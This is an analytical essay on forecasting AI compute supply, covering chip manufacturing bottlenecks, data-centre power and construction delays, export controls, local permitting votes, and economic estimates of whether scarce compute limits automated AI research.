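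The suppliers did not foresee all of this. TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said in July that the company expected no bottlenecks to its expansion plans, but three months later the supply of equipment was tight.

A forecaster who correctly identified the input limiting chip production would therefore have been out of date within months. But the shifts between bottlenecks mattered surprisingly little for predicting total supply. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth continued through the shifts because high prices drew investment to whichever input was scarce.

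### From machines to computing power

Multiplying the figures for each link in the chain gives a forecast. Suppose half of the 65 EUV machines go to factories that make leading-edge processors and the rest go to memory makers. In practice, a machine might make around 600,000 exposures a year. If each wafer needs about 20 exposures, one machine supports about 30,000 wafers a year, and the 32 or 33 machines together support about 975,000.

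If a third of those wafers become AI chips, and each wafer yields 45 working dies of the largest size, the result is about 14.5 million dies a year, or about 23 million H100-equivalents at 1.6 per die. For comparison, Broadcom's third-quarter TPU shipments came to 8 million at an annual rate. Because lithography machines last for many years, this output would add to existing production, mostly from 2027 onwards.

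Only the first number in the calculation comes from a company's published plans. The others are rough assumptions, with plausible ranges as follows.

| Step | Low | Middle | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines shipped in 2026 | 60 | 65 | 70 | 1.2 |
| Share going to processor factories | 40% | 50% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Wafers per machine per year | 20,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 | 2.0 |
| Share of wafers used for AI chips | 12% | 33% | 90% | 7.5 |
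| Working dies per wafer | 35 | 45 | 55 | 1.6 |
| H100-equivalents per die | 1 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If the low and high figures are 10th and 90th percentiles, and the errors are independent, the combined spread is about 11. Most of it comes from uncertainty about the share of wafers that go to AI. Knowing that share exactly would reduce the spread to 3.7, while knowing the power of each die exactly would reduce it only to 9.2.

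This largest uncertainty depends on how much AI companies will pay compared with makers of phones and laptops, and on whether there is enough packaging and memory to use the wafers. It depends little on how fast anyone can build.

Forecasters can get around this problem by starting from CoWoS packaging capacity. AI chips took over 90% of it in 2025, so a forecast barely needs to estimate AI's share. Epoch AI estimates CoWoS supply from reports of capacity in wafers per month, then allows for the delay between making a component and shipping the finished chip. Packaging capacity gives forecasters less notice than wafer capacity, because a packaging line takes less time to build than a wafer factory. Forecasts based on CoWoS would also become less reliable if customers moved to the rival packaging that Wei welcomed.

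### How long growth of 2.5-fold a year could last

Computing power can grow 2.5-fold even though ASML plans to make only 30% more machines in 2027, partly because each year's machines add to those already running and partly because chips keep improving. Chipmakers have also been shifting wafers from other products to AI, but that can't continue indefinitely. AI used 12% of advanced dies in 2025, so its share can rise at most 8.3-fold.

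If the supply of advanced wafers grows 20% a year and the computing power from each AI wafer grows 40%, the total computing power of new AI chips will grow about 1.7-fold a year while AI's share of wafers stays constant. For 2.5-fold growth, that share would have to rise by almost half every year, and AI would be using every advanced wafer in the world by around 2030. After that, growth would drop to 1.7-fold unless factories expanded or chips improved faster.

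Growth of 2.5-fold a year compounds to 98-fold over five years, and 1.7-fold a year to 14-fold. If those rates are reasonable estimates of the 90th and 10th percentiles, the high and low outcomes after five years differ by a factor of about seven, similar to the spread for transistor costs.

That range may be too narrow. Even the past growth rate depends on what one counts and from when. Epoch AI has estimated that total AI computing capacity grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2022, and that the capacity of NVIDIA chips alone grew 2.3-fold a year from 2019. From the same starting point, five years at the first rate would produce six times as much capacity as five years at the second. Raw operations per second are also an imperfect measure of what chips can do. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

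### Do longer lead times slow growth?

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that longer lead times will slow growth in computing power. The argument depends on companies having to wait longer when they need more chips. An AI company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but if it needs more than the world's factories can produce, it has to wait for someone to build another factory.

| What the company must do | Investment in computing power | Lead time in years |
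|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| Significantly upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

Lead time rises by four to five years between $30 million and $300 billion, a span of four tenfold increases, which is how Epoch AI gets its figure of one extra year per tenfold increase. The rise is uneven, since going from an upgraded factory to a new one adds two to three years by itself. In the same essay, Epoch AI also mentions a figure of eight months per tenfold increase and considers four months plausible.

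The argument also depends on how investors behave. Epoch AI thinks they will pay for perhaps a tenfold expansion, wait to see what the resulting AI earns, and then decide on the next, rather than pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. Every increase in lead time would then delay the next decision as well.

Epoch AI applied this to OpenAI, which probably had over $15 billion worth of computing power. At 2.2-fold growth a year, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times move the date to around 2035, a five-year delay, because the waits accumulate. If the delay of one year per tenfold increase were counted only once, it would postpone the cluster by only 1.8 years, since a trillion dollars is 67 times $15 billion.

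There has been little sign of this slowdown so far. Growth in the computing power sold each quarter fell from roughly sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold, but most of that fall came before Epoch AI made the argument. Epoch AI found hints of a further slowdown since 2024, but they were not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before NVIDIA's new Rubin chips, whose sales had not yet appeared in the company's accounts.

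The argument was mainly about individual companies, and the evidence on them weighs against it. Epoch AI estimates that spending on computing power is now growing about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Both rates are higher than the 2.2-fold annual growth that was expected to slow.

It is still too early to reject the argument, because its longest delays apply at scales that no single company has reached. Growth should also slow because AI companies cannot outgrow the chip industry forever. A company with a tenth of the world's AI computing power would have all of it in a little over five years if its computing power grew fourfold a year while the world total grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI expects the leading companies' growth to become more closely tied to total production within a few years. Faster growth would then require the whole industry to speed up, when capital spending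 on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

### The record of older forecasts

In 1975 Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, correctly predicted that the number of components on a chip would double about every two years. Intel's first microprocessor had about 2,300 transistors in 1971, and NVIDIA's H100 had 80 billion in 2022. That is 25 doublings in 51 years, or about one every two years. The forecast may have been partly self-fulfilling, since chipmakers and their suppliers used it to plan their research.

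Related trends were less durable. Processors' clock speeds also rose for decades, then stalled in the mid-2000s when the chips became too hot.

Forecasts of particular technologies have been much less accurate. In the late 1990s the industry hoped to use EUV lithography in mass production by the mid-2000s, but Samsung and TSMC started only in 2018 and 2019. The main difficulty was the light source, which fires a laser at droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second. Although the industry had enough money and demand, the source was for years far too dim to process wafers at a useful speed.

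Even so, transistor counts stayed close to the trend throughout the delay, because chipmakers kept using the older immersion machines and exposed each layer several times to get finer patterns. A forecast of EUV's arrival would have been wrong by more than a decade, but forecasters could have predicted transistor counts without considering EUV. In the recent bottlenecks, too, the total was easier to predict than how it would be reached.

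In forecasts a few years ahead, the larger errors come from booms and slumps. Worldwide chip sales fell by about a third in 2001, after the internet boom. Shortages from 2020 to 2022 delayed car production, and then a glut cut memory makers' revenue by about a third in 2023. Such cycles recur because factories take years to build, so the capacity that many companies order while prices are high all arrives together.

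The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026 follows this pattern. Memory makers cut investment during the glut, so they had little spare capacity when AI demand surged. HBM worsened the shortage because it takes roughly three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary memory. Wei said in July that rising component prices were hurting sales of consumer products, and joked about envying a memory maker's 86% gross margin. Margins that high usually lead companies to build many new factories, so another glut is possible in a few years.

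Wei also explained why demand is hard to judge. Every customer tells TSMC the truth about how many chips it needs, Wei said, but "all the truth together is not a truth". If three AI companies each plan to win half the market, their honest forecasts add up to 150% of it. TSMC now checks the progress of its customers' data centres to make sure its chips won't sit in storage.

Suppliers' recent forecasts have mostly been too low. In October 2025, ASML (2025) predicted that its 2026 sales would be at least as high as its 2025 sales, which was correct but of little use. ASML later reported 2025 sales of €32.7 billion, and by July 2026 it expected €43–45 billion for the year, an increase of 31–38%. TSMC has also raised its expectations repeatedly. In October 2025 it was confident that its AI revenue could grow by more than 40% a year, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*.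 In January 2026 it forecast annual growth in the mid to high fifties, in percent, over five years, and in July its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said only that growth was "stronger and stronger". Over five years, revenue would grow 5.4-fold at 40% a year and 9.5-fold at 57%.

Companies have reasons to be cautious in public, so these revisions may exaggerate how surprised they were. Still, the people with the best information about orders changed a five-year forecast by nearly a factor of two in three months.

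### What money can change in two years

Some supply limits ease quickly when customers pay enough. AI companies can outbid phone makers for wafers. TSMC can convert older equipment and get more wafers out of existing factories. ASML can upgrade machines that customers already own, and it does not need new clean rooms for its planned expansion, according to Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

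Factories already under construction can also open earlier than planned. 张 reports in *台积电法说会* that TSMC has moved the start of production at its second Arizona factory up to the third quarter of 2027. TSMC also plans to start volume production at a new 3-nanometre factory in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, in the first half of 2028. It presented the Tainan factory to investors as an addition in 2026, so an experienced company building near its existing plants may need much less than Epoch AI's four to five years. The full lead time is somewhat longer than the announcement suggests, because companies start planning a factory before they announce it.

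More money can do little to ease other limits within two years. TSMC's next generation of chips, A14, should enter volume production in 2028, and spending more in 2026 could not bring the following generation forward by much. A new competitor could not appear quickly either, because customers need about five years, according to Wei, to learn a manufacturer's technology, test chips on it and reach full-volume production. In July, TSMC promised another $100 billion for Arizona, enough for at least four more factories, but declined to give a schedule.

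The supply of chips up to about the end of 2028 therefore depends mostly on machines and buildings that companies have already ordered. Forecasting errors over that period should come mainly from how customers share out the wafers. After that, supply depends on investments that nobody has yet made. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports that in October TSMC's Wei could not say whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders while TSMC expanded.

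### Export controls

Governments can change who gets chips much faster than companies can build chip factories. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese AI companies had been using NVIDIA chips located in other countries. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access completely.

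Such a rule probably matters little to a forecast of the world's total computing power while chips are scarce, since another customer will buy whatever a Chinese company can't use. TSMC said in 2025 that it could reach its AI growth target even with the Chinese market restricted. But the rule could cause a very large error in a forecast of what a particular country or company can do. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses Chinese-designed chips, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

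Controls on manufacturing equipment could also affect the total. China accounts for about 20% of ASML's expected sales in 2026, or nearly €9 billion. A complete ban would leave some of those machines for other customers but also encourage China to develop its own, and both effects are hard to estimate.

A forecaster does better to prepare separate forecasts for looser and tighter export rules, and give each a probability, than to treat rule changes as random noise around a growth trend. The rules change on a particular day, sometimes loosening and sometimes tightening, and no construction gives advance notice as it does for a new factory. The same approach applies to a war or blockade around Taiwan, where TSMC is building 13 of its new factories, because a trend fitted to the years since 2019 includes no such event.

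## Forecasting electric power and data-centre construction

A chip can't be used until a data centre can power and cool it. In September 2026, two of Meta's sites had completed or nearly completed buildings that were idle because they lacked electricity. A forecast of AI's computing power therefore has to cover turbines, transformers and permits as well as chips.

### From empty land to running chips

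A large data centre needs a site, permits, a power supply, transformers that change the electricity to a usable voltage, cooling equipment and chips. The power can come from the grid or from on-site generators. Gas generators also need air-pollution permits and usually a pipeline.

Much of this work can happen at once. A developer can order turbines before clearing the land, and chip suppliers can fill an order while builders put up walls. But builders need a roof before they can fit out the halls, and technicians need power and cooling before they can switch on the chips and test the network between them. Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, and longer if power or cooling is missing.

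OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, the first in its Stargate programme, went through these steps quickly. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that the developer, Crusoe, got a permit for a 360-megawatt gas power plant six days after applying. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, land clearing began at the end of May 2024, and the first of eight buildings was running 16 months later.

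A data centre can't open until every essential item is ready, so each item adds to the risk of delay. If six items each have an 80% chance of being on time, and their delays are independent, the chance that all six are on time is only 26%. This means a schedule can look cautious for every item when the project as a whole will probably slip.

### How long power equipment takes

Buyers of large gas turbines face some of the longest waits. A Mitsubishi Power executive told S&P Global that delivery takes five years and that order books are full through 2030. Worldwide demand for gas-fired capacity has passed 100 gigawatts a year, compared with an average of 30 in the decade before the pandemic. Siemens Energy told S&P Global that it had no free slots until its 2028 financial year, and that slots for 2029 and 2030 were filling quickly.

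GE Vernova had firm orders for 53 gigawatts of gas equipment in July 2026 and reservations for another 63, according to Turbomachinery Magazine (2026). It expected to reach an annual output of 20 gigawatts in the third quarter, 24 in 2028 and 30 in 2030. If output rises evenly between those targets, the company will make about 113 gigawatts by the end of 2030, just short of the 116 that customers had ordered or reserved.

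A forecaster can already estimate how many large turbines the industry will deliver in 2029, which is good evidence for the predictability claim. Manufacturers could still change their plans. Cleanview reports that the three largest have avoided expanding much because they lost money when a gas boom ended in the early 2000s, so the shortage results partly from a business decision.

Transformers take less time, but still years. Power Magazine cites a second-quarter 2025 survey in which large power transformers took 128 weeks on average, and generator step-up transformers, which raise a power plant's output to the voltage of the transmission grid, took 144. Waits were not much shorter by March 2026, when *24+ Month Lead Times* (Fayyaz, 2026) reported over 24 months for large transformers in most major markets and close to 36 to 48 months for some specialised units. Before the pandemic, the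 usual wait was 7 to 14 months.

Grid connections are the hardest of the three to forecast. According to Cleanview, between 2022 and 2024 the wait in Northern Virginia grew from two years to as many as seven, and Ohio's biggest utility stopped taking requests. Walton (2026) reports in *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* that by August 2026 developers had asked to connect an estimated 474 gigawatts in Texas. That is more than five times the Texas grid's record demand. Most of those projects will probably never be built, partly because developers can apply in several places and build in only one. An applicant's wait depends on how many of the projects ahead of it drop out, which nobody knows in advance.

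### Colossus, Abilene and Hyperion

In 2025 Epoch AI compared three well-known data-centre projects. xAI (now SpaceXAI) completed its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days. Crusoe aimed to bring the Abilene data centre to 1.2 gigawatts in about two years. Meta's Hyperion, in Louisiana, was due to take four to five years.

Colossus's 122-day build time is less impressive than it sounds because xAI started with an existing building. It installed 100,000 graphics processors in a disused appliance factory, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10*. Colossus has since grown to about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and Anthropic now uses it.

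Its successor is a better test of speed at large scale, although it too started with an existing building. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the first land clearing to February 2025. The company put gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get them approved sooner. By June 2026 the site had 946 megawatts of IT power, the power available to the computers alone. By late November it had 1,246 megawatts and was the largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knew of. Total facility power, which also covers cooling and other equipment, is usually 1.2 to 1.4 times as high as IT power.

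Abilene has taken somewhat longer than planned. Epoch AI estimates that it reached its full size, 824 megawatts of IT power or about 1.2 gigawatts in total, on 1 November 2026, 29 months after land clearing began. The date is uncertain because Oracle, which owns the chips, has confirmed only six of the eight buildings. Epoch AI inferred when the last two opened from how long earlier ones took.

Outsiders have also found it hard to tell how much of Abilene was running at a given time. In mid-April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted four buildings as operational. The third and fourth had looked complete from above since March. Five days after that count, Oracle wrote that 200 megawatts were running, enough for only two buildings, and Epoch AI's *Changelog* halved the estimate. The same revision moved the date for the last two buildings from July to November.

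Hyperion is still on its slow schedule. Builders began clearing land in December 2024, and by September 2026 they had completed three of the nine buildings and nearly finished installing their cooling, but none of the buildings was running chips. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects the first 1,117 megawatts of IT power at the end of 2028, about two years after those three buildings were completed. That is when the utility Entergy expects to finish two gas plants next to the site. The rest of the power depends on another plant due in 2029.

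The 122-day timeline is for a converted factory, while the five-year timeline, about 15 times as long, is for a campus that needs its own power plants. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) found that the large US sites it tracked in 2025 took between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to one gigawatt, counting projected dates. A forecaster can narrow that range by asking at the outset whether a usable building already exists and when the power will arrive.

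### Scoring a forecast

In the same November 2025 publication, Epoch AI named five sites that would probably pass one gigawatt of total facility power during 2026, and gave a month for each.

| Site | Forecast | Outcome | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | January | March | 2 months |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | February | Between April and mid-June | 2–4 months |
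| Fayetteville, near Atlanta (Microsoft) | March | 0.8–0.9 GW in late November | Over 8 months |
| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | May | 0.8–0.9 GW in late November | Over 6 months |
| Abilene, Texas (OpenAI) | July | About 1 November | 4 months |

Most of these outcomes are also estimates, made by multiplying Epoch AI's figures for IT power by 1.2 to 1.4. The Microsoft site may be smaller than expected, since Epoch AI had called it borderline. The late November figure for Prometheus is based on the assumption that its gas plants started on time. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* describes rows of weatherproof tents there that were finished by August, before those plants were ready.

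All five sites were late relative to forecasts made at most nine months ahead. Longer-range forecasts have slipped too. Epoch AI has pushed back its estimate for Hyperion's first phase by about a year from January 2028, and its estimate for the completion of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin from September 2027 to the second quarter of 2028.

The forecast looks better as a prediction of total capacity. If all five sites had kept to schedule, they would have had at least 5 gigawatts between them by the end of July. They had about 4.3, assuming the Microsoft site had already reached its November size, so they were about 14% short in total, even though Prometheus and Abilene each had only around half a gigawatt.

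A delay of a few months also adds only a modest error to capacity forecasts. Epoch AI finds that the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, a forecast that is four months early overstates capacity on a given date by a factor of 1.3. Uncertainty about current capacity is larger. In Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, about 80% of estimates of a site's current IT power should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. If errors in each direction are equally likely, the top of that range is about twice the bottom.

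Individual sites were finished later than scheduled, but a forecast based on the overall trend was still too low. In 2025 Epoch AI calculated that the power of the largest AI supercomputer had been doubling every year and would reach 9 gigawatts in 2030 if that continued. Working backwards from that figure gives about 0.56 gigawatts for 2026. By June, Colossus 2 had 0.95 gigawatts for its computers alone, 1.7 times as much and about nine months ahead of the trend. The comparison is imperfect because several companies share Colossus 2, so it may not operate as one supercomputer. Companies probably started much bigger projects than the trend implied and finished them a little late.

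Forecasts of electricity use have instead been too high. In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency warned that American data centres could use over 100 terawatt-hours in 2011, up from 61 in 2006. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory later estimated that they used about 70 in 2014, mainly because operators had learned to do more work with each server and each unit of power. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* reports that the laboratory now projects data centres will use 6.7% to 12% of US electricity in 2028, up from 4.4% in 2023. Even for a forecast only a few years ahead, the high end is 1.8 times the low end.

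### Projects that go very wrong

*How Big Things Get Done* (2023), by Bent Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner, reports that only 8.5% of the more than 16,000 large projects in Flyvbjerg's data met both their budget and their schedule. The size of the overruns varies greatly by project type.

| Type of project | Average cost overrun | Share of projects at least 50% over budget | Average overrun among those |
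|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% | 204% |
| Information technology | 73% | 18% | 447% |
| Buildings | 62% | 39% | 206% |
| Fossil-fuel power | 16% | 14% | 109% |
| Wind power | 13% | 7% | 97% |
| Electricity transmission | 8% | 4% | 166% |
| Solar power | 1% | 2% | 50% |

These figures measure cost overruns, not delays, though long delays usually raise costs. Flyvbjerg and Gardner give no separate figure for AI data centres, which combine several of these project types.

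Cost overruns on information technology projects have a long tail, meaning that a few extreme cases account for much of the average. The worst 18% of projects overran by 447% on average, which contributes 80 percentage points to the overall average. Since the overall average is 73%, the other projects must have come in about 9% under budget on average. Someone who looked at five projects chosen at random would have a 37% chance of seeing none of the worst 18%, and might conclude that budgets were reliable.

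Limited data on past projects weakens the argument that physical lead times make the late stage predictable. Analysts can measure how long recent projects took, but only a handful of AI data centres have passed one gigawatt. Such a small sample may include none of the worst delays, so nobody knows how long those will be. A sample of completed sites also leaves out the projects that companies abandon.

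Solar farm construction goes well because crews repeat one small task many times. They get better at it, a mistake with one panel does little harm, and part of the farm can sell electricity before the rest is complete. A nuclear reactor is closer to a custom-made object that produces nothing until it is finished. AI data centres are in between. The Abilene data centre has eight similar 103-megawatt buildings, which could open one at a time but depend on shared power equipment.

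Building many sites also averages out errors, up to a point. Suppose there are N data centres of equal size, each forecast has a typical error of σ, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ. The typical error in the total is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

Epoch AI covers 99 AI data centres with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. For 99 sites of equal size with a typical error of 50% at each, the error in the total is only 5% if the errors are independent. If they have a correlation of 0.2, it is 23%, and adding more sites hardly reduces it. A leaking roof affects one site, but a shortage of turbines or a fall in AI share prices affects most sites together, which makes their errors correlated.

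The long tail of delays causes less error in a forecast of total capacity than in a forecast of when one site will open, because a late site can't reduce the total by more than its own capacity. If Hyperion misses 2028, the total for that year is the same whether the site opens in 2029 or 2040, but the difference matters to a company whose plans depend on that site.

### Permits and votes

Turbine makers' order books show their production limits years ahead, but a county board or state governor can stop a project within weeks, even if the developer has the money and equipment to build it.

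On 3 November 2026, US voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures to restrict construction, spread across ten states. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents worried about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

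By then the results of the town votes were not very surprising. AIAIAI.FYI cites a Gallup survey from March in which 71% of US adults opposed AI data centres in their area. A Pew survey in the summer found that 54% thought data centres were mostly bad for the environment, up from 39% in January. In 2024, when developers were choosing sites, it would have been difficult to foresee that so many towns would vote on the matter at all.

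State governments can have a larger effect. In August 2026 the Texas governor, Greg Abbott, called for an audit of data centres waiting to connect to the grid, and the grid operator delayed its review of applications. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) estimates that about 300 large projects could face delays, though the order does not cover many others. DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit* says the operator expected to finish the audit by December. In September Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits, as Cobler (2026) reports in *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*. Texas has 15 of the 99 sites that Epoch AI covers, the most of any state.

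These decisions will probably have little effect on computing power before 2028, because they mostly affect new applications, and a project that had not started by late 2026 would usually need more than a year to open. After that, the effect depends on whether opposition stays local. A single town's ban may only send a developer to the next county, but pauses in several large states at once would reduce the national total. Forecasts therefore need separate scenarios for these cases, as they do for export controls.

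### Ways around the grid

Developers who can't wait for the grid often generate their own power. Cleanview reports that OpenAI's partners are building 6.8 gigawatts of generation at Stargate sites. Because large turbines take so long to get, they have bought turbines derived from jet engines, fuel cells, and more than 670 piston engines for one Texas site. Waits for jet-derived turbines then grew quickly too.

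On-site gas power is expensive. Crusoe's chief executive put the cost of its data centres at $19.2 billion per gigawatt including the gas plants, according to Cleanview. A typical data-centre building costs $9–11 billion per gigawatt without chips. Companies may accept the extra expense because the chips cost even more, about $30 billion per gigawatt of server power by Epoch AI's estimate.

The evidence on speed is mixed. Colossus 2 grew very fast on gas turbines, but Abilene fell behind schedule and went offline for days at a time in its first winter because of problems with power and cooling equipment. New Carlisle, which uses grid power, passed one gigawatt before either.

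Generating power on site also doesn't avoid politics. Project Jupiter, a Stargate site in New Mexico, is meant to run on 2.45 gigawatts of gas-powered fuel cells, but in March 2026 the state's Land Office blocked a pipeline that would have supplied it. In September Oracle, the main tenant, sent the developer a notice that would let Oracle delay payments if the site misses its 2028 opening date (Wheatley 2026, *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*). Oracle says the project is still on schedule.

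Solar power with batteries takes a lot of equipment, though it needs no pipeline and few turbines, which are scarce. Panels in a sunny region produce about a quarter of their peak output on average, so one gigawatt of steady power requires at least four gigawatts of panels. Covering 15 hours without useful sunlight takes 15 gigawatt-hours of batteries, and cloudy weeks require more panels and batteries or a backup generator. A solar farm that feeds the grid also needs a generator step-up transformer. Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* attributes the shortage of these transformers largely to the growth of renewable power.

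Companies can also build abroad. A data centre in Johor, Malaysia, grew from about 34,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 280,000 in January 2026, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's planned site in the United Arab Emirates could reach 2 million in 2028. Voters in Ohio or Texas have no say over these projects, but the US government can refuse to allow exports of the chips they need.

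## Working out whether scarce computing power holds back automated research

Forecasts of chip and electricity supply predict the pace of AI progress only if computing power is still the main constraint once research labour is plentiful. That depends on whether a thousand times as many researchers could make good progress on the same chips, or whether most of them would have to wait for chips to test their ideas.

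### Why research needs experiments

Researchers usually can't tell from theory whether a new way of building or training an AI system is better, so they train models with and without it and compare the results. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because the copies would have to wait for experiments to finish and some of their ideas would build on earlier ones.

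Experiments already use most of the compute that AI companies devote to research and development. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of this compute for the final training runs of its products. The other 90% went to experiments and other runs that never fed directly into a product. The proportions were similar at Chinese companies.

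### How far labour can replace compute

Economists often describe how two inputs combine by using a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply one to AI research:

F = (γK^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

F is research effort, K is experiment compute, and L is research labour, human or AI. The weight γ (gamma) is between 0 and 1 and sets how much compute counts relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution is σ (sigma). When labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising laboratory will use about σ% more compute per researcher.

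At an elasticity of zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like buses and drivers. Below 1 they are complements, and the scarce input caps research effort. Above 1 they are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. At exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ).

Suppose the weights are equal, K, L and F all start at 1, and research labour then rises a thousandfold while experiment compute stays the same.

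- **At an elasticity of 0.5**, both inner exponents are −1, so research effort is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/1,000), or about 2. However much labour the laboratory adds, research effort can't go above 2.
- **At 1**, research effort is the square root of 1,000, or about 32.
- **At 2**, it is (0.5 + 0.5 × √1,000)², or about 266.

The effect of extra labour also depends on the weights given to compute and labour. At an elasticity of 1, each input's weight equals its share of spending, and Ho and Whitfill guess that compute makes up about two-thirds of AI companies' research spending. With that weight, a thousandfold increase in labour raises research effort tenfold, compared with 32-fold if the weights are equal.

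Early-stage forecasters could mostly ignore the elasticity. If labour and compute both grow tenfold, research effort grows tenfold at any elasticity. This helps explain why the split between labour and compute made so little difference to the dates in METR's eight-parameter model. Automation would increase labour much faster than compute, so late-stage forecasts depend heavily on the elasticity.

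### Two answers from the same laboratories

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Staff numbers came from the data company PitchBook, and data on training compute and chip rental prices came from Epoch AI. Wages came from financial statements where possible, and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites.

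If companies greatly increased their compute per employee when compute became cheaper relative to staff, the elasticity is high. Whitfill and Wu tested this in two ways.

Their baseline specification counts raw compute, so an hour on a given chip is equally useful for research however large the company's main models are. It gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which makes labour a good substitute for compute. The second specification counts the experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest training run. If that run grows tenfold, each useful experiment also needs ten times as much compute. This specification gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

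An invented example shows how one set of accounts can support both answers. Over some period, wages double, the price of compute falls to a tenth, and the compute used in the largest training run and the company's research compute per employee both increase 100-fold.

Compute has become 20 times cheaper relative to labour, and the company uses 100 times as much of it per person, which implies an elasticity of about 1.5. But a full-size experiment now costs ten times as much as before, or five times as much relative to wages. The company still runs exactly as many of these experiments per employee, which implies an elasticity of zero. Which estimate is right depends on whether useful experiments must grow with the largest training runs.

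Neither estimate is secure. Adding the size of the largest training run to the calculation changes the answer completely, which counts against the baseline because it should make no difference if raw compute is the right measure. The baseline elasticity also falls to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. They call this result qualitatively similar, although it puts compute and labour just on the complementary side of 1. In practice, 0.89 is still much closer to 1 than to zero, since with equal weights on compute and labour, a thousandfold increase in labour would raise research effort about 16-fold.

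The second estimate has a more basic problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company in every year. The estimate therefore depends on how staff numbers changed with prices, and contains no direct evidence about how many experiments anyone ran. Whitfill and Wu warn that it "could be badly wrong" for this reason.

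The assumed ratio also looks far too low if 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments. A wrong ratio would not affect the result if the true ratio had stayed constant, because the method uses only changes over time, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

It matters a lot which estimate is closer to the truth. Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity is below 1 and compute is fixed, software progress can accelerate without limit only if discoveries make later discoveries easier, by enough that human researchers alone could have set off such an acceleration. They consider this condition fairly implausible.

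### Evidence that could decide between them

The most direct evidence would be a yearly record of the size of AI companies' experiments. The second specification is better if the useful experiments grew in step with the largest training runs, and the first is better if researchers kept learning what they needed from small runs.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive and ask companies to publish their spending on experiments by area and over time. They also suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. Such a trial would be cheaper with AI labour than with people. Ho and Whitfill also propose randomising compute budgets, and testing how often algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. They acknowledge that only a few organisations could afford the large runs.

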